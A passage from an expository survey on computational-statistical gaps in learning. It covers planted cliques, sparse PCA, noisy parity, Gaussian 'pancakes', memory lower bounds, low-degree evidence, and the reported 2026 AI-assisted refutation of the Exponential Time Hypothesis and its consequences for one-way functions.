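The square root comes from chance variation in how many people each person knows. Each person knows about 500,000 others, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to the clique adds about $k/2$. Members of a clique of 1,000 therefore know about 500 more people than they otherwise would, which is one standard deviation. In a clique of 40, the difference is only about 20 people, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation among a million people. Better algorithms combine the weak evidence from many members. The best nearly linear-time algorithm, by Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari (2015), finds cliques of about $0.61\sqrt{n}$.

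An algorithm can find smaller cliques by guessing members. Suppose it guesses one member correctly and keeps only the people that member knows. About half the outsiders drop out while the rest of the clique stays, so the ratio of $k$ to $\sqrt{n}$ grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. When $k$ is near $\sqrt{n}$, about one random guess in $\sqrt{n}$ is correct. Offsetting a halving of the clique's size takes two correct guesses, which multiplies the running time by about $n$. For any fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$, some polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques of that size, but the exponent grows without limit as the fraction shrinks, and no polynomial-time method is known for cliques of size $n^{0.49}$.

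Kunisky and Mao lowered these exponents by counting small patterns of acquaintance. Each pair counts as +1 if the two people know each other and −1 if they don't. The algorithm multiplies these numbers along the edges of a small connected pattern and adds up the products over every possible placement of the pattern. In a purely random graph the products mostly cancel, whereas inside a clique they are all +1. Richer families of patterns reveal smaller cliques but take longer to count. The table gives the exponent $\tau$ of the running time $n^\tau$ for randomised algorithms. The theorems apply to very large $n$, so the sizes for a million people are only illustrations.

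| Clique size divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | Size for a million people | Earlier exponent | New exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.429 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.332 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.215 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.107 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |

The 2.37 in the third row is the exponent of the fastest method for multiplying two square matrices that was available when Kunisky and Mao wrote in September 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 2.25, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). This lowers the exponent in the third row to 2.25 but does not change the $\sqrt{n}$ barrier.

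Planting many small cliques doesn't obviously make detection easier either. *Multiple Planted Structures Below $\sqrt{n}$* (2026) considers $t$ separate cliques of size $k$, where $k$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$ but the total $kt$ is far above it. It conjectures that detection becomes feasible when $tk^2$ reaches about $n$, which is when the extra acquaintances start to become detectable in the total count for the whole graph. Among a million people, the threshold would be about a hundred cliques of 100.

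Finding the clique is at least as hard as detecting it, and not much harder. According to *Upper bounds on the theta function of random graphs* (2025), one can turn any efficient test that is right often enough into an efficient algorithm for finding the clique, though the algorithm needs a slightly larger $k$. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a public-key encryption scheme on two assumptions, one of which is the conjecture.

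### A direction that involves few variables

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the direction involves only $k$ of the $d$ measured variables. The learner receives $n$ samples from a normal distribution with covariance matrix

$$I + \theta vv^{\mathsf{T}},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ is a hidden direction of length 1 with $k$ nonzero entries, and $\theta$ is the extra variance along it. It has to tell these samples from pure noise, which has covariance $I$.

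Suppose there are a million variables, 50 of them matter equally, and $\theta = 1$. Each relevant variable then has a variance of 1.02 instead of 1, and any two relevant variables have a covariance of 0.02 or −0.02. Leaving out constant factors, a learner could in principle succeed with about $k\ln(d/k)/\theta^2$ samples, or 500, by checking every group of 50 variables. The simplest efficient method picks the variables with the largest sample variance and needs about $k^2\ln d/\theta^2$ samples, or 35,000. Ordinary principal component analysis, which ignores the sparsity, needs about $d/\theta^2$, or a million, and is better than picking by variance only when $k$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

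Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet linked this gap to the previous one in 2013. They showed that an efficient test that worked with substantially fewer than $k^2$ samples, for a somewhat broader class of distributions, would also detect planted cliques far smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Efficient methods have since removed logarithmic factors, but the number of samples they need still grows as $k^2$.

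### Parity with noise

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its $d$ input bits are 1. Without noise, it is easy to learn. As the forum post *The subset parity learning problem* explains, each example is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, so a learner can recover the subset from about $2d$ examples by Gaussian elimination, in about $d^3$ steps.

Now let every label be wrong with probability 0.1, and let $d$ be 1,000. A label then carries up to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about the subset, so about 1,900 examples suffice in principle. A learner with unlimited time could go through all $2^{1000}$ subsets and choose the one that agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels. Elimination breaks down because it adds hundreds of equations together. The sum of $L$ noisy labels is correct with probability

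$$\tfrac12\left(1 + 0.8^L\right),$$

which is 82 per cent for two labels and 51.4 per cent for 16. For 500 labels, the advantage over a coin flip is less than $10^{-48}$.

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives the classic algorithm, which adds far fewer equations together. For $d = 1{,}000$, the learner could divide the input bits into five blocks of 200. Given enough examples, many pairs agree on the whole first block, and adding such a pair cancels that block. Three more rounds cancel the next three blocks, so each remaining equation is the sum of only 16 examples. The learner then looks for equations with a single 1 left in the last block. Each one's label gives the value of one bit of the secret and is correct 51.4 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over several thousand such equations can identify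 that bit. However, the method needs on the order of $2^{200}$ examples to find enough pairs that agree.

With the best choice of blocks, time and data both grow as $2^{O(d/\log d)}$, slightly slower than exponential. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, still gives this as the benchmark. Researchers commonly assume that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no such algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability when $d$ is large.

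As with the fixed-key file, the hidden subset is structure under Finzi and colleagues' definition, even though no known method could find it. For a million examples, the best model stores the subset in about 1,000 bits, plus some code, and leaves about 469,000 bits of noise in the labels, compared with a million bits for a learner that can't find the subset.

### Layers hidden in a Gaussian cloud

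The hidden pattern can also be geometric. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced continuous learning with errors, a version of a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. In one form, the learner receives points in $n$ dimensions that look like a standard Gaussian cloud in every direction except a hidden one. The points lie close to evenly spaced planes perpendicular to that direction, so the distribution is a mixture of thin Gaussian layers, often called "pancakes". The layers are about $1/\gamma$ apart, where $\gamma$ is a parameter of the problem.

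Someone who knows the direction can see the layers by projecting the points onto it. A learner with unlimited time could find the direction by trying a fine grid of directions, and the number of points it would need grows little faster than $n$. But the grid contains exponentially many directions, and projecting onto a slightly wrong one blurs the layers into an ordinary bell curve.

A faster test looks for a direction in which the variance is unusual. The layers change the variance by an amount that shrinks like $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ for some constant $c$, so the test needs about $e^{O(\gamma^2)}$ points. This is useful when there are few layers, but the number of points becomes exponential in $n$ when $\gamma$ reaches $2\sqrt{n}$. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for $\gamma$ at or above this value would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers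 believe to be hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to approximate the length of its shortest vector.

As with parity, the difficulty depends on noise. If the layers are exponentially thin, a standard algorithm for simplifying lattices finds the direction from about $n$ points in polynomial time. For thicker layers and large $\gamma$, nobody has an efficient method.

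Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers about encryption based on lattice problems, which Anthropic released on 30 November 2026. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two lattice-based encryption standards, but the attacks would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of such systems.

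### Too little memory

The evidence for all these gaps is that no one has found an algorithm that closes them. In 2016, Ran Raz proved a gap for learners with limited memory without relying on any unproved assumption. The learner has to learn a parity from noiseless examples that arrive one at a time. Raz showed that with fewer than $d^2/25$ bits of memory, any learner needs an exponential number of examples, however much computation it does on each one.

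Gaussian elimination stores up to $d$ equations of $d$ bits each, so it uses about $d^2$ bits of memory and roughly $d$ examples. A learner could instead keep one candidate subset in memory, test it on new examples, and move on to the next when it fails. This takes little more than $d$ bits, but the learner may have to try up to about $2^d$ candidates. According to the theorem, any learner with much less memory than Gaussian elimination needs a number of examples exponential in $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$, this applies below 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, although the subset takes only 1,000 bits to write down.

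The result also gives an encryption scheme that is secure against any attacker whose memory is below the limit, even one with unlimited computing time. Gillat Kol, Raz and Avishay Tal later extended the bound to sparse parities. If the subset contains somewhat more than $\log d/\log\log d$ bits, a learner needs either more than linear memory or more than polynomially many examples.

### Buying time with data

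In these problems, a learner with more data often needs less computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces the idea to the founders of learning theory, who expected a tradeoff between the number of examples and the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron confirmed it in the 1990s. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they constructed learning problems in which an efficient learner needs more examples than are necessary in principle, by any chosen polynomial factor.

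Suppose the labels come from a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, but one example in a thousand also reveals a random bit of the key. A few hundred examples determine the key, but only a learner that can search all keys would find it from so few. After about 700,000 examples, an efficient learner has typically seen every bit. It could also stop after seeing 100 bits and search the roughly 270 million possibilities for the other 28.

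Sparse principal components allow a smoother trade, which Yunzi Ding, Dmitriy Kunisky and colleagues analysed in 2019. Instead of single variables or groups of 50, the learner checks every group of $\ell$ variables. In a group made up of relevant variables, the variance along the right combination exceeds 1 by $\theta\ell/k$. Chance fluctuations across all groups reach about $\sqrt{\ell\ln d/n}$. The pattern becomes visible when the excess is larger than the fluctuations, which requires

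$$n \gtrsim \frac{k^2\ln d}{\theta^2\,\ell}.$$

For the example with a million variables, this gives the following figures, again without constant factors.

| Variables in each group | Samples needed | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 17,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 7,000 | $10^{29}$ |

Halving the amount of data thus squares the amount of work.

Vadim Lyubashevsky found a similar tradeoff for noisy parity in 2005. A learner can learn from only $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ examples, for any small constant $\varepsilon$, if it runs for time $2^{O(d/\log\log d)}$, somewhat longer than the algorithm of Blum and colleagues. It makes up for the missing data by adding its examples together in many combinations.

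Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy $k$-XOR Problem*, works out how data, noise and time interact when each equation involves only $k$ of the $n$ hidden bits. The task is to tell noisy equations from equations with random labels. In principle $2n$ equations are enough, because one can compute the largest number of them that any single choice of the hidden bits satisfies. The fast algorithms instead look for a set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel, and add up the labels in that set. With random labels the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas with noisy equations it is the sum of the errors, which is usually 0 if the set is small enough to contain few errors.

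More equations make it possible to find smaller sets, and smaller sets tolerate more noise. The table shows roughly how many equations the fast methods need for 10,000 hidden bits with three bits per equation.

| Share of wrong labels | Equations | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Gaussian elimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Bangachev's method |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | Find two equations with the same three bits |

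Earlier methods needed a million equations for the middle row as well. Bangachev's method sets aside a small group of the hidden bits and looks at equations that have exactly two bits outside it. Each equation links its two outside bits in a graph, where short loops are easy to find. Adding the equations around a loop cancels all the outside bits, and elimination then cancels the remaining bits.

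Among 100,000 equations, some sets of about 100 cancel, but the fast method finds only sets of about 1,000. A learner that could find the smaller sets would tolerate ten times as much noise. According to Bangachev, whether anyone can find them quickly is a wide-open question.

The exhaustive test has become faster. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables when each condition involves three of them. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

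$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

As *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes, one can therefore also find the choice that satisfies the most conditions in less than exponential time, if the number of conditions is proportional to $n$. An equation on $k$ bits is equivalent to $2^{k-1}$ such conditions, and a choice that breaks the equation violates exactly one of them. The speed-up therefore also applies to noisy equations, even when there are only $2n$ of them. The time is still very far from polynomial. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists several central hardness hypotheses that were refuted within weeks with the help of AI, so any "best known" figure here may become outdated.

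### What trained networks do with parities

Neural networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn a parity over a large unknown subset of the bits, even without noise. The gradient is an average over examples, and this average is almost the same whichever subset is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the underlying theorem, which says that a learner that sees only approximate averages needs either exponentially many of them or exponential precision. *The subset parity learning problem* stresses that this result requires no assumption about P and NP, and that Gaussian elimination solves the same problem quickly.

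Sparse parities, in which only $k$ of the $n$ bits matter, are feasible to learn when $k$ is small. With $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, there are about 3.9 million possible subsets, so 30 noiseless examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. In 2022 Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained several standard kinds of network on such problems, including two-layer networks and transformers. The number of steps the networks needed to learn the parity grew as $n^{O(k)}$, close to the lower limit for methods that rely on averages. For most of the training, the loss stayed at the level of guessing, and then it dropped abruptly.

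Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that the networks made steady progress toward the right subset during the plateau, rather than searching at random until they hit on it, although this progress didn't appear in the loss. In a simple network with random starting weights and even $k$, the average gradient is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ for a relevant bit and $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ for an irrelevant one. For 100 bits with four relevant ones, these are about 0.001 and 0.00001. An average over $m$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the difference begins to show after roughly a million examples. Until then, the weights on the relevant bits grow too slowly to affect the predictions.

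A plateau like this also distorts the prequential estimate of structure, which is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss stays at 1 bit for a million examples and then falls to zero. The estimate is zero if a researcher stops the run during the plateau, and a million bits if the run continues past the drop. Since 22 bits are enough to specify the subset, the million bits reflect how long the network took to find the pattern.

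Later work found ways to learn from somewhat fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues showed in 2023 that wider networks can do this, because some of their many neurons happen to start with weights that favour the relevant bits. In 2024 Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples, or a million for the case above, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

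Changing the data reduces the required computation much further. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2024) studied a simple transformer that learns to compute a parity in stages, first combining the relevant bits in pairs and then combining the results. Training took a single gradient step when the data included the correct intermediate results, but the same kind of training took a very large number of steps without them.

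## How strong is the evidence that such structure is out of reach?

Gradient descent fails on large noiseless parities that Gaussian elimination solves easily, so a proof that structure is hidden from every efficient learner has to cover all algorithms. Raz gave such a proof for learners with little memory, but nobody has given one for learners with limited time.

The natural way to prove that structure is out of reach is to show that finding it requires large circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, because a circuit with about $T\log T$ gates can carry out any computation of $T$ steps. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that even one problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, needs circuits that grow faster than linearly with the input. Claims of hidden structure therefore rest on indirect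 evidence.

### Reductions

A reduction turns instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first. Berthet and Rigollet reduced planted cliques to sparse principal components, and Bruna and colleagues reduced lattice problems to Gaussian layers. Reductions between statistical problems are hard to find because the new instance must have the right distribution. For example, a graph with a planted clique has to become something that looks like samples from a normal distribution.

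The lattice reduction gives stronger support than the clique reduction because it assumes only that the lattice problem is hard in the worst case. An algorithm that finds the layers in typical data would solve every instance of that problem. The clique reduction assumes that finding planted cliques is hard in random graphs, which could turn out to be easier than graphs in general.

A hardness result proved by reduction is only as strong as the assumption it starts from. For example, Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, though impractical, solves two lattice problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, in quasi-polynomial time, or about $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$, as Aaronson explains in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). These problems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, whereas the result about Gaussian layers starts from general lattices. Still, the attack removes the support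 for anything that relied on RingLWE being hard for quantum computers.

### Learners that see only averages

Another approach is to prove that a broad class of algorithms fails. In 1993 Michael Kearns defined the statistical-query learner, which has no access to individual examples. It chooses a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1, queries its average over the data, and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$. Estimating the average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. Many standard methods, including gradient descent on large batches, can work this way.

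For parities, the limit follows from a short calculation. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $\chi_S(x)$ be the parity over the subset $S$, written the same way. Only the part of the query that depends on the label matters, and this part has the form $q_1(x)\,y$. On uniformly random inputs, parities over different subsets are uncorrelated, so

$$\sum_S \left(E[q_1(x)\chi_S(x)]\right)^2 = E[q_1(x)^2] \le 1.$$

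At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can therefore move the average by more than $\tau$. For every other subset, the learner may receive the same answer it would get if the labels were coin flips. With 1,000 input bits and a tolerance of one in a million, which corresponds to about a trillion examples, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of roughly $10^{301}$ subsets, so the learner would need about $10^{289}$ queries.

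This bound covers only learners that work from averages. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that gradient descent on one example at a time can emulate any efficient learner when run on a network designed for that purpose. So the bound is good evidence about ordinary training on large batches but weaker evidence about efficient learning in general.

### Low-degree polynomials

The most widely used heuristic asks whether any polynomial of low degree in the data can distinguish data with a planted pattern from pure noise. It measures the best such polynomial by its advantage,

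$$\mathrm{Adv}_D = \max_{\deg f \le D} \frac{E_{\text{planted}}[f]}{\sqrt{E_{\text{noise}}[f^2]}}.$$

If the advantage stays close to 1 as the problem grows, polynomials of degree $D$ fail. In his 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that for noisy and suitably symmetric problems, every algorithm that runs in roughly $n^D$ time also fails in that case. Researchers usually take a degree slightly above $\log n$ to represent polynomial time, since polynomials of about that degree can imitate methods based on eigenvalues.

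The calculation for planted cliques uses the same products of +1s and −1s along small patterns of acquaintance that Kunisky and Mao count. For a pattern on $v$ people, the product averages zero unless all $v$ belong to the clique, which happens with probability about $(k/n)^v$. There are about $n^v$ placements, so each shape of pattern adds about

$$n^v \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v} = \left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^v$$

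to the squared advantage. With a clique of 100 among a million people, $k^2/n$ is 0.01, and a pattern on three people contributes about one millionth. With a clique of 2,000 the ratio is 4, and larger patterns contribute more. The change comes at $k = \sqrt n$, which is also where the known polynomial-time algorithms stop working.

The main argument for the heuristic is that similar agreement holds in many other problems, but the heuristic has failed on some.

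### Algorithms that beat the predictions

Noiseless parity is the oldest example of polynomial degree overstating a problem's difficulty. Gaussian elimination solves it in polynomial time, but its degree makes it look exponentially hard. The simplest informative product multiplies a label by all the relevant bits, so a parity over 500 bits needs a polynomial of degree 501.

Lattice reduction gave a second example in 2021. Ilias Zadik, Min Jae Song and colleagues studied points in $d$ dimensions that are Gaussian except in one hidden direction, along which every point lies at exactly +1 or −1. Low-degree methods need about $d^2$ points, or a million when $d$ is 1,000. But any 1,001 points $x_i$ in 1,000 dimensions satisfy a linear relation $\sum c_i x_i = 0$, and anyone can compute the coefficients. Along the hidden direction, the relation becomes

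$$\sum_i c_i b_i = 0, \qquad b_i = \pm 1.$$

If the coefficients are known to enough digits, almost certainly only one choice of signs and its mirror image satisfy this equation, and lattice reduction finds them quickly. So 1,001 points are enough, rather than a million.

Both algorithms fail when the data contain a little noise, and Hopkins's conjecture excludes them for this reason. However, algebraic methods can sometimes tolerate noise. Blum and colleagues showed that their algorithm for noisy parity runs in polynomial time if the parity depends only on roughly the first $\log d \log\log d$ of the $d$ input bits. With 65,536 input bits, for example, the parity would use some subset of the first 64, and there are $2^{64}$ such subsets. The number of subsets grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, so no efficient statistical-query learner can learn these parities.

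In 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai, Jun-Ting Hsieh and colleagues refuted a general form of Hopkins's conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They constructed a planted distribution over graphs with $n$ vertices that satisfies the conjecture's conditions: the pure-noise graph has independent edges, relabelling the vertices doesn't change the planted distribution, and the problem stays solvable after noise flips a small share $\varepsilon$ of the edges. Polynomials of degree up to $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ fail to solve the problem, so the conjecture implies that any algorithm would need nearly exponential time. But an algorithm that decodes a hidden polynomial from noisy values solves it in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, also mention that the known counterexamples to the low-degree method use decodable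 codes.

The refutation doesn't extend to the narrower conjecture that failure at degrees well above $\log n$ rules out polynomial-time algorithms, because $n^{O(\log n)}$ is more than polynomial. Buhai and colleagues also describe a pattern that can be detected in polynomial time from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, although polynomials of much higher degree fail to detect it. But the entries of the pure-noise matrix are not independent in that case, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

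Apart from the eigenvalue example, the successful algorithms exploit exact algebraic structure in the form of linear equations, integer relations or codes. Nobody has found comparable structure in planted cliques or sparse principal components, so the heuristic deserves more trust there than in problems built from equations.

### Learning and measuring compressibility

Cryptography connects many of these questions to a single assumption, that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that they exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average.

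To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, let $f$ take a length $\ell$ and a program of $\ell$ bits, run the program for $t$ steps, and output $\ell$ and the string it prints. Anyone who could invert $f$ could compute $K^t(x)$ for an $n$-bit string $x$ by using the inverter to look for a program of length 1 that prints $x$, then one of length 2, and so on. The length of the first program found would be $K^t(x)$.

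The inverter only has to work on typical outputs of $f$, so the proof must show that it also works on typical strings. Every $n$-bit string has a program of at most $n + c$ bits that simply contains the string. A random length and a random program therefore produce $x$, together with the length of its shortest program, with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{n+c}\,2^{-(n+c)}.$$

This is only a polynomial factor smaller than the probability of $x$ under coin flips, so an inverter that fails rarely enough on the outputs of $f$ must also succeed on most random strings.

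In the other direction, a one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs have short, fast programs. Almost no random string has one, so an algorithm that always computes $K^t$ correctly can distinguish the two. An algorithm that is correct only on average may not, because an ordinary generator's outputs are such a small share of all strings that it could be wrong about every one of them. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator whose outputs keep nearly $n$ bits of entropy, so there are too many for the algorithm to be wrong about them all.

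An efficient general-purpose learner would also break one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks. The most demanding is to extend any efficiently generated sequence, and the least demanding is to guess labels slightly better than chance when both the rule and the inputs come from known efficient procedures. An efficient method for any of the five would rule out one-way functions. These tasks cover every rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, so the result doesn't conflict with the success of neural networks on natural data, where the rules may be much easier to learn.

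### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. Nobody knows which one is real.

| World | What is true there | What an efficient learner could find |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Any rule with a short, fast program |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but typical instances are easy | Enough to do all five of the learning tasks |
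| Pessiland | Some typical instances are hard, but one-way functions don't exist | The time-bounded complexity of typical strings |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | No structure in pseudorandom data |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | No structure in pseudorandom data or in messages encrypted with a public key |

In Algorithmica, data would be the only limit. Goldberg and colleagues give the classical bound for a learner that outputs a rule of at most $\ell$ bits that fits all its examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

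$$\frac{\ell\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 1,000-bit rule, about 70,000 examples give an error rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. If P = NP, the learner could also find such a rule in polynomial time.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that structure can be hidden from efficient learners, because P and NP also differ in Heuristica. The theorems about pseudorandom data and epiplexity assume that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Goldberg and colleagues also list as open whether an efficient algorithm for MINKT, the problem of recognising strings that short, fast programs can produce, would imply P = NP.

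### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

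Both companies' algorithms count the solutions instead of just finding one. Dias and Lima illustrate one of OpenAI's methods with three yes-or-no variables and two conditions, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. Because the two conditions share $x_2$, one cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply the counts.

The method replaces $x_2$ in the second condition with the blend $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$. Summing the product of the two conditions over all settings gives $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second condition depends only on $x_3$, so the sum splits into $3 \times 1 = 3$. This value and the slope of −2 determine the line, which gives the answer, 5, at $T = 0$. For large problems, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the hard part is finding enough values of $T$ at which the problem nearly splits.

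### What happens to functions with small circuits

The refutation affects one-way functions that small circuits can compute. Suppose a circuit with $s$ gates computes $f$ on $n$ bits, and an observer wants to find an input that gives a known output. Brunner and colleagues describe the standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT. It introduces a variable $z$ for each gate's output and a few conditions that make the gate work correctly. For $z = x \vee y$, for example, the conditions are

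$$(\neg x \vee z), \quad (\neg y \vee z), \quad (x \vee y \vee \neg z).$$

Fixing the output variables then makes every solution a valid input. The problem has about $n + s$ variables and a bounded number of conditions per variable. OpenAI's algorithm solves such problems in $2^{O(N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps for $N$ variables.

If the circuit has linear size, for instance $s = 10n$, then $N = 11n$ and the running time is $2^{o(n)}$. So no function with linear-size circuits requires $2^{cn}$ steps to invert. This includes Oded Goldreich's 2000 candidate one-way function, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. Because the algorithm counts solutions, an observer could also use it to compare how many inputs fit the data if the next bit is 0 and how many fit if it is 1. The observer could then predict that bit as well as one with unlimited computation, still in $2^{o(n)}$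 steps if the circuit for the data has linear size.

The gain disappears for slightly larger circuits. With $n\log n$ gates, the exponent grows like $n\sqrt{\log n}$, so the method is slower than trying all $2^n$ inputs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for problems whose solution must be connected, because the natural way to express connectedness takes about $n\log n$ variables. The method doesn't help with ordinary noisy parity either. Writing out $2d$ equations with about $d/2$ unknown bits each takes roughly $d^2$ gates, so the algorithm of Blum and colleagues remains much faster.

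### Which hardness results lose their support

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow lists results that depended on ETH or its stronger version. Under ETH, finding the largest clique in a graph with $n$ vertices takes $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, and no algorithm for finding a clique of size $k$ does fundamentally better than $n^{O(k)}$. Fortnow stresses that such results can be true even though ETH is false, but the $2^{cn}$ bound is also false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* includes independent set among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, and a clique is an independent set in the graph with edges and non-edges exchanged.

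Much of the rest still holds in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. For example, ETH ruled out running times of $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ for 3-SAT problems that can be drawn in a plane without crossings, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$.

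Other long-standing conjectures were refuted in the same month. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports new algorithms from Anthropic for finding three numbers that sum to zero, in time $n^{1.9992}$, and for finding all shortest paths in a network, in time $n^{2.9995}$. Researchers had believed that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. In the post, Bill Gasarch reproduces the reasons he gave two years earlier for believing this, mainly that many people had tried to do better and failed. He also mentions that the Unique Games Conjecture, a favourite of his, turned out to be true.

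Much of the evidence that planted cliques and noisy parities are hard to find also rests on past failure to find an efficient algorithm. These refutations weaken that evidence, especially for claims about exact exponents. For a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2 per cent smaller than $n^2$. No comparable result has given a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem that researchers thought needed exponential time.

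### Security against polynomial time

The theorems about pseudorandom generators and epiplexity assume only that polynomial-time observers fail, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is far from polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1, its general bound for a million variables is about $2^{700{,}000}$ steps. Trying every setting takes $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps, and an $n^3$ algorithm takes about $2^{60}$. The refutation is also compatible with a stronger assumption, that breaking a function with an $m$-bit key takes $2^{\sqrt m}$ steps.

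The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, and the existence of one-way functions is still an assumption.

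### Cost at the sizes real learners face

Asymptotic results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but a real learner has a problem of one size. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof and found that, with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the guaranteed running time beats brute force only when the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind OpenAI's best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the methods people already use to solve such problems.

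For an observer who lacks the key to the ChaCha20 cipher, the bound is no improvement on trying every key. A straightforward circuit for one 64-byte block of keystream has about 64,000 gates. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound for that many variables is about $2^{19{,}000}$ steps, whereas trying every key takes $2^{256}$.

A problem that is hard asymptotically can be easy at a particular size. No known algorithm for noisy parity runs in polynomial time, but exhaustive search can find a noisy parity over 60 input bits by testing $2^{60}$ candidates. At 1,000 operations per candidate, the compute for a training run of $10^{25}$ operations could test about $2^{73}$.

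For learners with a fixed budget, the exponent of a polynomial can matter as much as whether the running time is polynomial or exponential. If we ignore constants and apply the asymptotic formulas to a million people, Kunisky and Mao's improvement reduces the number of operations needed to find a clique of about 107 from $10^{27}$ to about $2 \times 10^{22}$. A budget of $10^{25}$ operations, which was too small before the improvement, is then more than enough.

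## What are natural latents, and what sort of reasoner do their theorems assume?

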